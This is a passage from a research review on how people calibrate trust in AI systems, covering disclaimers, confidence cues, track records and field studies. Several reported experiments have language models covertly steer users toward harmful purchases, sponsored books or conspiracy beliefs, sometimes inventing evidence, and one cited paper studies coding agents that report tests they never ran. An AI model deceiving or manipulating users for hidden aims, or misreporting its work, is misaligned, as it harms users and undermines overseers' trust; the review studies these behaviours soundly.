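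An experiment in Germany, published in 2026, seems at first to contradict this result. In it, 508 people read a conversation in which a chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half first saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its answers might be of poor quality. The disclaimer had no detectable effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. It lowered their ratings of the chatbot's objectivity, but by less than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance to count as meaningful.

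But everything the chatbot told participants was true. Nahar and colleagues found no effect on true answers either, so the two results are compatible. A disclaimer that lowered trust in this conversation would have made people's judgments worse. The researchers would have needed to include errors to find out whether a disclaimer helps people notice them.

In the German experiment, 55% of participants failed a question about what they had read on the chatbot's data sources. Excluding them didn't change the results, so inattention can't be the whole explanation. Still, if so many people miss a disclaimer in a study they are paid to complete, regular chatbot users probably stop noticing the one at the bottom of the screen.

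### Showing people how a model can fail

A more specific warning could show users the kind of mistake a system makes. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with an AI system that classifies skin lesions. They randomly assigned 418 people in the United Kingdom to one of five introductions:

- no example predictions;
- two confident predictions;
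- two unconfident predictions;
- one of each;
- one of each, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

Each participant then judged one of five sets of 15 cases, each with a different mix of right and wrong predictions. For every case, participants saw the AI's melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction. They rated each prediction from 0 to 100 for trust, trustworthiness and accuracy. They also filled in a general trust questionnaire before and after the task.

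Ventura and colleagues conclude that only the demonstration of the model's limitations reliably affected calibration, and only in the case-by-case ratings. They measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and six benchmarks, such as the AI's accuracy on the cases each person saw. The group that saw the demonstration differed from the group with no examples on three of the six benchmarks for trust and on four for estimated accuracy. The general questionnaire showed no difference once the analysis adjusted for people's prior attitudes and knowledge.

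This isn't clearly an improvement, because the demonstration raised trust. People who saw it gave individual predictions an average trust rating of about 73, compared with 67 for people who saw no examples, and their estimates of accuracy were about six points higher. Such a rise brings ratings closer to a benchmark only if they started below it. Publishing a model's weaknesses to make users more careful might instead raise their trust.

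It isn't clear why trust rose. People may have rewarded the candour, or the extra examples may have made the system feel familiar. The group that saw one example of each kind but no demonstration gave trust ratings between those of the other two groups, and did not differ detectably from either. The comparison with the group that saw no examples therefore can't isolate the effect of disclosing limitations.

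On average, the set of cases explained 31 percent of the variation in how well trust ratings were calibrated, while the introduction explained 3 percent. Ventura and colleagues infer that participants were picking up on the quality of the predictions. But much of the 31 percent may come from the way calibration was calculated. The benchmarks differed between sets, so the ratings' distance from them would have varied even if everyone had rated every prediction 70. The set of cases explained only about 6 percent of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

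The analysis also compared average ratings with overall benchmarks, so it can't show whether any introduction helped people trust the right predictions more than the wrong ones. The data could probably answer this, since the researchers know which predictions were right and recorded a rating for each.

### What the more helpful cues had in common

The cues with the best results gave people something to compare with the answer. A source let them compare it with an outside page, a contradiction let them compare one sentence with another, and an explanation that cited clues led quiz players back to the question. Confidence scores gave people nothing to compare, and people mostly took them at face value, so the scores could be only as helpful as they were accurate.

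The warning doesn't fit this pattern, because it slightly improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones even though it didn't indicate which answers were wrong. This is a problem for a strict version of the information view. A cue that contains no information about an answer can still help if it makes people examine the answer more carefully.

When a confidence display fails, designers need to know whether the scores were poor or people used them badly. Few user experiments report enough to tell, which is the largest gap in this evidence. A better experiment would measure how well the real scores predict which answers are right, then randomly assign people to see those scores, the same scores shuffled between answers, or no scores.

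None of the experiments with human participants tested a cue's presence and absence on both a stronger and a weaker version of the same system, and none shows what happens when mistakes are rare. The AI was wrong half the time in three of the experiments, and Nahar and colleagues showed people answers of which two thirds contained errors.

Whether a warning is worth having depends on how often the AI is wrong, because when most answers are right, even a small loss of trust in them adds up. Suppose a warning leads people to reject an extra 10 percent of wrong answers and an extra 1 percent of right ones. If 50 of 100 answers are wrong, the warning prevents 5 mistakes and loses 0.5 right answers. If only 2 are wrong, it prevents 0.2 mistakes and loses about 1 right answer, so it is worth having only if a mistake does at least about five times as much harm as losing a right answer. An experiment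 with a few hundred people could easily miss a 1 percent loss.

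## Do people learn how reliable a system is by using it?

Misleading cues would matter less if people learned how good a system is by using it. A patient who trusted a symptom checker for its sleek design might trust it less after three wrong diagnoses. Ventura and colleagues inferred that people can detect the quality of an AI system's predictions within 15 cases, but their evidence was weak. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, people adjusted their trust when shown a model's score, but in ordinary use people mostly have to judge a system's reliability for themselves.

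### Five conversations with one assistant

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can learn how reliable a system is by using it. In the first of four experiments, 123 American psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard, and the students got about half right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", for up to five minutes per question. The advisor was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for.

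In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. After each conversation, the students answered the question again and then saw the correct answer.

In the fifth conversation, which was the test, the model always argued against the student's own answer and was right about half the time. The groups differed only in how good the model's earlier advice had been, so that was the likely reason if one group switched to the model's answer more often. Switching measures reliance rather than trust, but the difference between groups shows how much the earlier advice affected that reliance.

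Some students would have switched anyway because they were unsure. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of this as:

(1 − confidence) ÷ 2

A student who has no idea (confidence 0) would switch half the time by chance, and that rate falls to zero for a student who is certain (confidence 1). The first experiment used a test question that the student felt especially unsure about. Average confidence was 0.21, which makes the chance rate about 40 percent.

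The table shows how often people switched in the final conversation of each experiment. The chance rates for the second and fourth experiments come from people's average confidence.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% | 40% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% | 39% |
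| 3: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | n/a | 21% | 3% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | n/a | 48% | 3% |
| 3: Bare hint | Yes | 25% | n/a | 6% | 3% |
| 3: Bare hint | No | 19% | n/a | 16% | 3% |
| 4: GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | n/a | 5% |
| 4: Another person | Yes | 51% | 45% | n/a | 5% |

In the first experiment, the track record clearly affected how often students switched, but 61 percent is high for an adviser that has just been wrong four times in a row. On a two-choice question, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because listeners can choose the opposite answer. Students who had fully learned the pattern would therefore have switched less often than chance.

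The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students who never saw the correct answers. This time the track record made no detectable difference. But almost everyone switched, which left little room for a difference to appear, and the two experiments took place at different times with different students.

Jones and colleagues dealt with both problems in the third experiment, which had 420 students. They randomly assigned the feedback and made the test much harder for the model, which had to talk students out of the correct answer they were most confident about. With feedback, students switched 67 percent of the time if the model had always been right and 21 percent if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, they switched 38 and 48 percent of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If switching is used as a measure of trust, the tracking slope is (67 − 21) ÷ 100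 = 0.46 with feedback and −0.10 without.

Half of the students in this experiment got a single message with the supposed correct answer instead of a conversation. They switched much less often, but the pattern was similar.

### Why the percentages differ so much

The 67 and 21 percent in Jones and colleagues' summary come only from the final conversations of the third experiment, though they are easy to mistake for averages across all four experiments. The 61 percent from the first experiment is higher than the 21 percent mainly because students were unsure of their answers in the first experiment and nearly certain in those final conversations.

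Students' confidence in their answers also explains a rebound in the first experiment. When the always-wrong model disagreed with students, its success rate fell from 56 percent in the first conversation to 35 percent in the fourth, then jumped to 61 percent in the last. The rebound occurred because the last conversation was the only one about answers students did not feel sure of, not because they had forgotten the model's mistakes.

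The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The 263 people who received advice were American adults recruited online, and all of them got feedback. They agreed with GPT-5 83 percent of the time and with human advisers 65 percent of the time. These figures pool all five conversations, including those in which the adviser argued for the answer the person had already given. In the final conversations alone, the rates were about 71 and 48 percent.

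A good track record helped GPT-5 far more than it helped human advisers. One reason may be that people give an adviser little credit for a right answer with a bad explanation. The human advisers had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned, often without understanding why it was right. When they argued for a true answer, 35 percent of their conversations contained a false statement, compared with 5 percent of GPT-5's.

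Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is "lost rather than gained". Trust does seem to start high, since GPT-5 persuaded 83 percent of the people it disagreed with in the first conversation, before it had any track record. The evidence that people don't gain trust is weaker. GPT-5's success rate rose only from 83 to 90 percent when it had always been right, but it argued for the truth more often in those first conversations than in the last ones. A fairer comparison, using the first conversations of people whose adviser was right half the time, shows a rise from 74 to 90 percent (p = 0.04). Trust that starts near the top of the scale also has more room to fall than to rise.

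### Learning from agreement

Earlier research on human advisers was more encouraging. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) asked 46 people to judge which of two boxes, visible for about a sixth of a second, contained more dots. Virtual advisers with photographs and recorded voices then gave their opinions. Some were right 80 percent of the time and others 60 percent. Over 500 rounds, people were more influenced by the more accurate advisers, even when they were never told which answers were right.

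They could have learned this from agreement. Suppose a person is right with probability a, an adviser is right with probability b, and their mistakes on a two-choice question are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

A person who is right 70 percent of the time will agree 62 percent of the time with an adviser who is right 80 percent of the time, and 54 percent of the time with one who is right 60 percent of the time. The difference is small but noticeable over many rounds. Pescetelli and Yeung think people do better than simply counting agreements, by giving more weight to agreement when they feel sure of their own answer.

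A person who is right only half the time will agree with every adviser half the time, so they can't use agreement to judge which advisers are reliable. The students in the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues were in roughly this situation. The researchers had also chosen two right and two wrong answers that each student had given confidently, so an always-right model and an always-wrong model each agreed with two of the four. Without feedback, students could identify the bad model only by the quality of its arguments.

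Participants therefore failed to learn partly because of how the experiments were designed. The design is still realistic in this respect, because people often ask chatbots about things they don't know. But people who ask about their own field would be better able to judge the answers.

Users who can judge a system only by whether it agrees with them might learn slowly how reliable it is. Suppose a user would get 70 percent of a set of yes-or-no medical questions right without help. The strong version of the invented medical assistant, which is right 90 percent of the time, would agree with that user on 66 percent of the questions. The weak version, which is right 60 percent of the time, would agree on 54 percent. The user would need about 260 answers from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference with an ordinary statistical test. A user who found out the correct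 answers would need about 30 from each.

Agreement can also mislead people. In a second experiment with 46 people, Pescetelli and Yeung separated agreement from accuracy by having some advisers share the participants' mistakes. Without feedback, people's trust ratings followed agreement and showed no detectable effect of accuracy. With feedback, accuracy mattered more, although people still preferred advisers who agreed with them.

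In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) tested whether people rely more on a model that agrees with them. They gave 301 people predictions about speed dates from one of three models, without any feedback. All three models were right on 70 percent of the first 20 dates, but they matched most people's confident answers on 40, 70 or 100 percent of those dates. On ten further dates, the models made identical predictions. People still followed the model that had matched the most answers more than the one that had matched the fewest, whether its predictions were right or wrong. A chatbot that tends to agree with its users could gain their trust this way without being more accurate.

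In a second experiment, 466 people saw a screen after the first 20 dates reporting that the model had been right on either 50 or 80 percent of them. Their reliance then depended mostly on that figure and no longer on agreement. If products can report an accurate score on similar questions, they may not need to correct users answer by answer.

### Losing and regaining trust

Many people can check some of a system's answers but not others. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves studied this in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (2024), with 300 people and a simulated AI that named either shapes or animals. Half of the items were familiar, such as circles and cats, and the rest were obscure animals or invented shapes, such as the "pyrangle". The AI was right 80 percent of the time in the first ten rounds, 20 percent in the next ten and 80 percent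 in the last ten. Participants received no feedback.

People used the familiar items to judge the AI on the unfamiliar ones. If the AI had just named a familiar item correctly, the odds that they would accept its answer for the next unfamiliar item were about 60 percent higher. That would raise a 50 percent chance of acceptance to about 62 percent.

This shortcut is sensible if the AI is about equally good at both kinds of item. It could easily fail with language models, since Kelly and colleagues found that models tend to do badly on the types of task people consider easy. It also didn't help much here, as people were right only about half the time when deciding whether to accept the AI's answers on unfamiliar items.

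Average trust fell by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale during the bad rounds. Before the AI improved again, most participants saw a message in which it apologised, denied responsibility, promised to do better or announced that its model had been updated. Trust recovered only partly among participants who saw no message. Among those who saw the update notice, it ended about 0.7 points higher than in the no-message group and above its original level. The apology worked detectably better than the denial, but not detectably better than no message.

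The AI improved by the same amount in every group, so these differences came from the messages. But no group saw an update notice for an AI that stayed bad. The notice might have helped people recognise a real improvement, or it might raise trust just as much after an update that changed nothing. Companies can announce updates very easily, so this is worth testing.

### When the mistake happens

People may not respond to accuracy alone, even when they can see every mistake. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 364 people to 16 groups. Participants acted as either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media, and each saw an AI classify 14 images. In most groups, the AI made one mistake, a false alarm about a harmless image. The mistake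 was either severe or mild and came first, last or at a random point. The other groups saw no mistakes.

After the last image, people rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5. Those who had just seen a severe mistake rated it 2.72 on average, compared with 3.35 for those who had just seen a mild one. The AI was right on 13 of 14 images in both groups.

Judging a system more harshly after a severe mistake is reasonable, because severe mistakes do more harm. Giving more weight to recent mistakes is harder to justify if the system stays the same, although they are more informative when the company may have changed the model. The timing result could also arise partly because participants rated the system straight after the last image. The combined effect of severity and timing was weaker when Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no mistakes (p = 0.08).

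They also conclude that people were less forgiving in the military role, because the comparisons between groups reached statistical significance only in that role. A severe final mistake lowered average trust by 0.85 points in the military role and 0.55 in the social media role, compared with no mistakes, but with about 23 people per group, the difference between those drops could easily be chance.

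### Why people fail to learn

People may keep following a bad adviser for at least three reasons. They may have no information about which answers were wrong, they may have that information but find the adviser's arguments more convincing, or they may be learning too slowly for a short experiment to detect.

The evidence mostly suggests that students failed to respond to the model's track record because they lacked information, not because persuasive talk hid it. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, feedback was the only difference between students who responded to the track record and students who did not. Students who saw only hints, which contain no arguments, also followed good and bad sources about equally often when they got no feedback. If persuasive talk had been hiding the track record, these students should have responded to it.

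Students without feedback still had some information. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the model disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81 percent of the time if it was right but only 48 percent if it was wrong. In the second experiment, they estimated that the always-right model had made fewer mistakes than the others. Yet this didn't affect how often they followed it at the end. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the model was unreliable.

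The samples were also too small to rule out a little learning. The 10-point difference in favour of the always-wrong model has a margin of error of about 20 points. That is compatible with a true advantage of 10 points for the always-right model, but not with one as large as the 46 points found with feedback.

Persuasive talk better explains why reliance stayed so high. In the third experiment, students switched 42 percent of the time after a conversation and 17 percent after a hint. In the first experiment, students rated the always-wrong model's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but most still took its advice at the end. Flattery may have contributed, since models that flattered people in their opening message were more likely to persuade them, but Jones and colleagues did not vary flattery experimentally.

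Slow updating is a poor explanation for the results without feedback, because reliance showed no trend across the conversations in the second experiment. When students got feedback, they could learn quickly. The share who followed an always-wrong source of hints fell from 29 to 4 percent over four questions. Slow updating might still explain some of the 61 percent in the first experiment. If a student has found chatbots right 90 times out of 100 and counts the new model as one more chatbot, four mistakes lower her estimate only to 90 out of 104, or 87 percent, and it would be sensible for her to follow the model on a question she is unsure about. If she had seen only ten earlier answers, nine of them right, her estimate would fall to 9 out of 14, or 64 percent.

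### What a longer study would need to measure

Five short conversations in one sitting are a poor substitute for studying someone who has used the same assistant for a year. The students also had no money at stake, which may have made them more willing to go along with the model.

The three explanations predict different results over a longer period. If people learn slowly, their reliance on good and bad assistants should gradually diverge even without feedback. If they have no information, their reliance should stay about the same however long they use the assistant. If persuasive talk is the problem, people should estimate the assistant's accuracy correctly but follow its advice anyway, and they should follow it less when the same advice comes as a bare hint.

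Researchers would have to measure how accurate people think the assistant is separately from how much they rely on it, at several points, and replace some conversations with hints. They should test people with both right and wrong advice. They could also make the assistant better or worse partway through and record how long people take to adjust.

The study would also need to record how much feedback people get in ordinary life. Jones and colleagues gave people either definitive feedback every time or none, but real feedback is often late, partial or wrong. A programmer may learn within seconds that a chatbot's code doesn't run, while someone who takes its advice about a pension may not find out for decades. Researchers could measure this by checking a sample of the assistant's answers themselves and noting whether and when each user discovered a mistake.

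Researchers would need records of what users did, because users' accounts of how carefully they check may not match their behavior. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that some users who said they verified a model's output completely also accepted its summaries uncritically. The records would also need to include people who stopped using the assistant. If the most disappointed users drop out, average trust among those who remain will rise even if nobody has come to trust the assistant more.

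## Do tests of accuracy apply to hidden aims and to real use?

Most of the experiments described so far varied how often a system was right, in short sessions where mistakes had little or no consequence for participants. They don't show whether trust would fall if a capable system worked against its users, or whether people behave the same way when they rely on a system for their own work.

### Changing the aim but not the competence

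An assistant can give bad advice because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because its developer has told it to favour someone else. To test whether trust responds to an assistant's aims, an experimenter can run one model under two sets of instructions, one to serve the user and one to steer the user towards a sponsor's product. Using the same model keeps competence fixed.

The disloyal version's advice also changes in quality, so if people trust it less, they may simply have noticed some bad recommendations. The experiment therefore also needs an honest but less capable version that is wrong as often as the disloyal one.

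Suppose the owner of the invented medical question assistant sells a remedy for the conditions covered by 40 of the 100 questions. The disloyal version below is as capable as the strong version, but it usually recommends the owner's remedy even when that is the wrong answer.

| Version | Right when the owner has a remedy to sell | Right on other questions | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and loyal | 36 of 40 | 54 of 60 | 90 |
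| Strong but disloyal | 6 of 40 | 54 of 60 | 60 |
| Weak but loyal | 24 of 40 | 36 of 60 | 60 |

The two strong versions are equally competent, and the two 60 percent versions are equally accurate overall, but the versions in each pair have different aims. A user who expects either 60 percent version to be right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated by the usual measure, but would be wrong to treat them alike, because the disloyal one is right 90 percent of the time when its owner has nothing to sell and 15 percent of the time when its owner has something to sell.

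A cue that passes an accuracy test can still fail when an AI system has hidden aims. A confidence label may work well on an honest assistant, but a disloyal one could attach high confidence to every answer that favours its owner.

### Do people trust a disloyal assistant less?

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave one model, GPT-4o, different aims. They had 233 people consult it about hypothetical purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. One group got a neutral assistant, and a second got one with a hidden instruction to steer them towards a particular harmful option. A third group's assistant had the same instruction and a list of psychological tactics, but the list made little difference to people's choices.

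People switched to a harmful purchase in about 60 percent of cases with either manipulative assistant. With the neutral assistant, they did so in 28 percent of cases according to the paper's results section, or 36 percent according to its abstract. For emotional problems, the rates were about 42 percent with the manipulative assistants and about 13 percent with the neutral one.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that people were largely unaware of the manipulation, because most of them still found the assistant helpful. This is slightly too strong for purchases. The share who found the assistant helpful fell from 97.5 percent with the neutral assistant to 87 percent with the manipulative one and 79 percent with the one that had tactics. In that last group, 29 percent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. People's opinions changed far less than the harm warranted. The study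 had no honest but incompetent assistant for comparison, so we can't tell whether people were reacting to the assistant's aim or to its bad advice.

In a larger set of experiments, trust was slightly higher when the model's task was to mislead. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a language model. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory, and in three of the four experiments allowed it to invent evidence.

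The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief in the theory rose by 14 points out of 100 when the model argued for it and fell by 12 when the model argued against it. Participants' general trust in AI technologies like ChatGPT, which they rated from 1 to 7, rose by 0.52 points when the model argued for the theory and by 0.37 when it argued against it.

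That difference (p = 0.03) amounts to only 2.5 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and Costello and colleagues had not planned the comparison. A second experiment, with ordinary GPT-4o, found a difference of about the same size that was not quite significant (p = 0.08).

Everyone had chosen a theory they half believed, so the model that promoted it also agreed with them, and the result doesn't show that people prefer a dishonest assistant. An experimenter could separate agreement from deception by including true claims that people half believe, since an honest model would agree with them about those. The trust question was also about AI in general, and nobody talked to a model that was only trying to inform them. The safest conclusion is that trust did not fall when the model misled people, even though 27 percent of its checkable supporting claims were false, compared with 12 percent when it argued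 against the theory.

The accuracy of individual statements is also a poor measure of honesty. In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate arguments. When it argued for the theories, only about 6 percent of its claims were false, and the automated fact-checker gave them an average accuracy score of 86 out of 100, almost as high as the 90 for its claims against the theories. The model still raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points, apparently by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

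### Error or deception?

Users could protect themselves better if they knew why an adviser was wrong. Someone with an ignorant adviser should double-check its answers to hard questions, while someone with a dishonest one should double-check any answer that could benefit the adviser's owner.

In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which students got feedback, an exit survey asked how often the adviser had said things that were wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, students gave a rating of 5.6 to the adviser that had been wrong in all four early conversations and 3.0 to the one that had been right in all four, so they had clearly noticed the difference. The survey then asked whether the wrong statements were honest errors or whether someone had instructed the adviser to argue for a wrong answer. For the always-wrong adviser, students rated the two explanations almost equally, with 5.7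 for error and 5.9 for instructed deception, although the researchers had in fact instructed it to argue for wrong answers.

Jones and colleagues infer that people are poor at telling ignorance from malice. The survey supports a weaker claim, because testing whether people can tell the difference would have required an adviser that was wrong out of ignorance, and the experiment had none. The average scores for error and deception could also be similar because some students were sure it was error while others were sure it was deception. The consent form had warned everyone that the study involved some deception, which may have raised the deception score.

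The adviser's four wrong answers in a row did give the students one clue that it might be misleading them on purpose. An adviser that guessed on two-choice questions would do that only about 6 percent of the time. But some questions had a tempting wrong answer, which an honest adviser might also have chosen.

### Labels that disclose the aim

If people can't detect a hidden aim, the obvious remedy is to disclose it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested disclosure with 2,012 frequent readers of e-books. Each chose a book from a real catalogue and could keep it or take a dollar instead. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so the sponsored books were no worse than the others on average.

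| How people found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

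The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. People who noticed no promotion received a score of zero.

The warning and labels roughly doubled detection, but the 5.7-point drop in sponsored choices could be due to chance. The margin of error also allows a drop of about 12 points, so the labels may have helped somewhat. When Salvi and colleagues later revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people who kept their book fell by 5 points even in the group that had seen the labels, which suggests that some of them had not taken the labels in.

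A reader may know that a recommendation is an advertisement and like the book anyway, so choosing a sponsored book wasn't necessarily a mistake. The experiment is good evidence that people seldom notice a hidden aim, but weaker evidence that labels don't work, because it didn't test whether people would follow a labelled recommendation that was bad for them.

### Can a study without risk measure trust?

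Jacovi and colleagues argue that many trust experiments can't measure trust, because trust requires risk and the participants have nothing to lose. An expert who inspects a model's reasoning without relying on it, like a teacher marking a student's work, may learn how trustworthy the model is but doesn't have to trust it.

*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) uses this argument to set requirements for experiments. Misplaced trust or distrust must have bad consequences, and participants must know about the risk and accept it by relying on the machine. Researchers must also vary how trustworthy the machine is, as they must on the causal view.

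The objection is partly about words. A person's estimate that a chatbot is right 80 percent of the time is worth comparing with its real accuracy, whether or not that person has anything to lose. The practical question is whether people behave differently when they have something to lose.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some had access to a language model that almost always got these questions wrong. Access to the model cut the share of "I don't know" answers from 36 to 6 percent in the first experiment and from 44 to 3 percent in the second.

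The other three experiments added a financial incentive for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request.

| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
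| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People were more careful with the AI when money was at stake. In the third experiment, they consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they were right more often. But having money at stake raised the share of "I don't know" answers by a similar amount whether or not people had the AI, so the gap between the two groups did not detectably narrow. In that experiment, the gap was 30 percentage points without money at stake and 33 with it.

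This cost people money under the payment rule. In the third experiment, people with the AI gave 16 right answers and 76 wrong ones per 100 questions, losing an average of 6 cents a question. People without it lost about half a cent a question.

Small stakes therefore reduced over-reliance on the AI, but most of it remained. This partly supports Jacovi and colleagues' objection, because a study without stakes would have overstated how often people follow bad advice. It doesn't show that such studies are worthless. A 10-cent stake is also too small to predict how people would act on advice about a drug dose.

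### What always-wrong advice can measure

Following good advice is sensible, so Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI would get wrong. If the AI had been right, a drop in "I don't know" answers might have been an improvement. Because the advice was wrong, every copied answer was an error that people could have avoided by declining to answer, so the design is a good way to measure over-reliance.

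The study can't measure whether trust tracks trustworthiness, because the AI was equally bad for everyone, so the tracking slope would have a denominator of zero. It also can't measure sensitivity, because the AI gave people almost no right advice to accept.

The design also can't show that people were unreasonable. Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on three stronger models, including GPT-5.5, which were often right on all but the hardest question. Someone used to those models had good reason to expect a useful answer. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the AI is usually right. A follow-up could give one group an accurate AI and another an inaccurate one, with the same questions and payments.

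### Trust and checking at work

Software development is a good place to look for evidence from real use, since many developers use AI tools every day and faulty code can be costly. Companies can also record how often developers accept a tool's suggestions, and some researchers have treated this acceptance rate as a measure of trust. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) object in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* that the rate also depends on time pressure, the task and the consequences of a mistake. They point out that many developers doubt the accuracy of AI assistants but use them anyway.

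Acceptance can have opposite causes, too. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) found that developers were more willing to accept suggestions on tasks they knew very well or hardly at all. Presumably those who know a task well can easily spot mistakes, while those who don't have little choice but to accept. An acceptance log would not distinguish between the two.

Surveys of how developers check AI-generated code rely on self-reports. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25 percent of 116 respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Those who more often accepted code because it looked right also reported more subtle bugs (correlation 0.66). Careless checking may well let bugs through, but developers who have recently struggled with a bug may also be readier to admit carelessness. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked code reviewers how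 much they trusted AI-written changes, and it warns that their answers may differ from what they do. Neither survey compared stated trust with a record of what people checked.

Such a record would also have limits, because not all checking works. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) notes that some studies found that people caught errors by inspecting their data by eye, while others found that doing so made people overconfident in wrong results.

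The honesty of coding agents may be easier to measure. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) compares agents' accounts of their work with records of what they did. Such a comparison could reveal, for example, that an agent reported a successful test it had never run. The paper treats developers' perceptions as a separate question, but researchers could ask the same developers how honest they think each agent is and check whether their answers match its measured honesty.

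Outside software, *Missing Pieces* (Chen, Sadeh and colleagues, 2024) studied 51 gig drivers, who carry passengers or make deliveries for companies such as Uber and DoorDash. The drivers repeatedly used an AI tool that recommended when to work and estimated their earnings, so a bad recommendation could cost them income. The study compared four ways of presenting the estimates.

Drivers who thought the estimates were accurate trusted the tool more and were more willing to rely on it. Showing a range of possible earnings raised trust, although the researchers had predicted it would lower trust by making the tool's errors more visible. More detailed estimates and hedged wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when their trust was low, so trust and reliance can diverge in the field as well as in the laboratory.

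These effects are uncertain because there were only about 13 drivers per design. Chen and colleagues also relied on drivers' perceptions of the tool's accuracy instead of varying that accuracy, so drivers who trusted the tool from the start may have judged its estimates more favorably.

### Combining control with real use

Experimenters can reply that field data don't reveal causes. Suppose a company finds that the employees who trust its assistant most also get the most accurate answers from it. Their trust might track its reliability, or they might be asking easier questions. Jacovi and colleagues note that data from systems in use are realistic, but researchers can't control them. Often, nobody knows which answers were right, either.

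But results from a controlled test on one topic in one country can be a poor guide to other topics and countries. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal and tested its influence on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Compared with one-sided information cards, the model influenced people most on financial choices and least on health. The cards were unusually persuasive on health, which may explain part of this gap. Results in India differed detectably from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons.

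A randomised experiment in a working product could largely address both objections. For several weeks, a company could randomly assign consenting users to one of two models it already sells, with or without the cue it wants to test. Users would be doing their own work, so mistakes would have real consequences for them, and random assignment would keep the keenest users from all getting the better model.

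Researchers would check a random sample of answers from each group to measure how reliable each model is on the questions people actually ask. They would also give everyone a few identical tasks with known answers, because people with a better model may start asking it harder questions. The product could record which sources people opened, which tests they ran and what they changed. In short surveys, researchers would ask separately how competent people think the assistant is and whose interests they think it serves.

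A test of aims should use something like shopping, where the harm is small, rather than medicine. As in the bookshop experiment, the company could choose sponsored products at random from a set of equally good ones. An assistant that favoured the sponsored products would then give advice about as good as a neutral one's, so any loss of trust would more likely be a response to its aim.

Consent is the hardest part. People who know that their assistant may favour a sponsor will be more suspicious than usual, but if the company doesn't tell them, it is deceiving its customers. A reasonable compromise would be to ask them to agree to unspecified changes to the assistant, let them return anything they buy, and tell them at the end which version they had.
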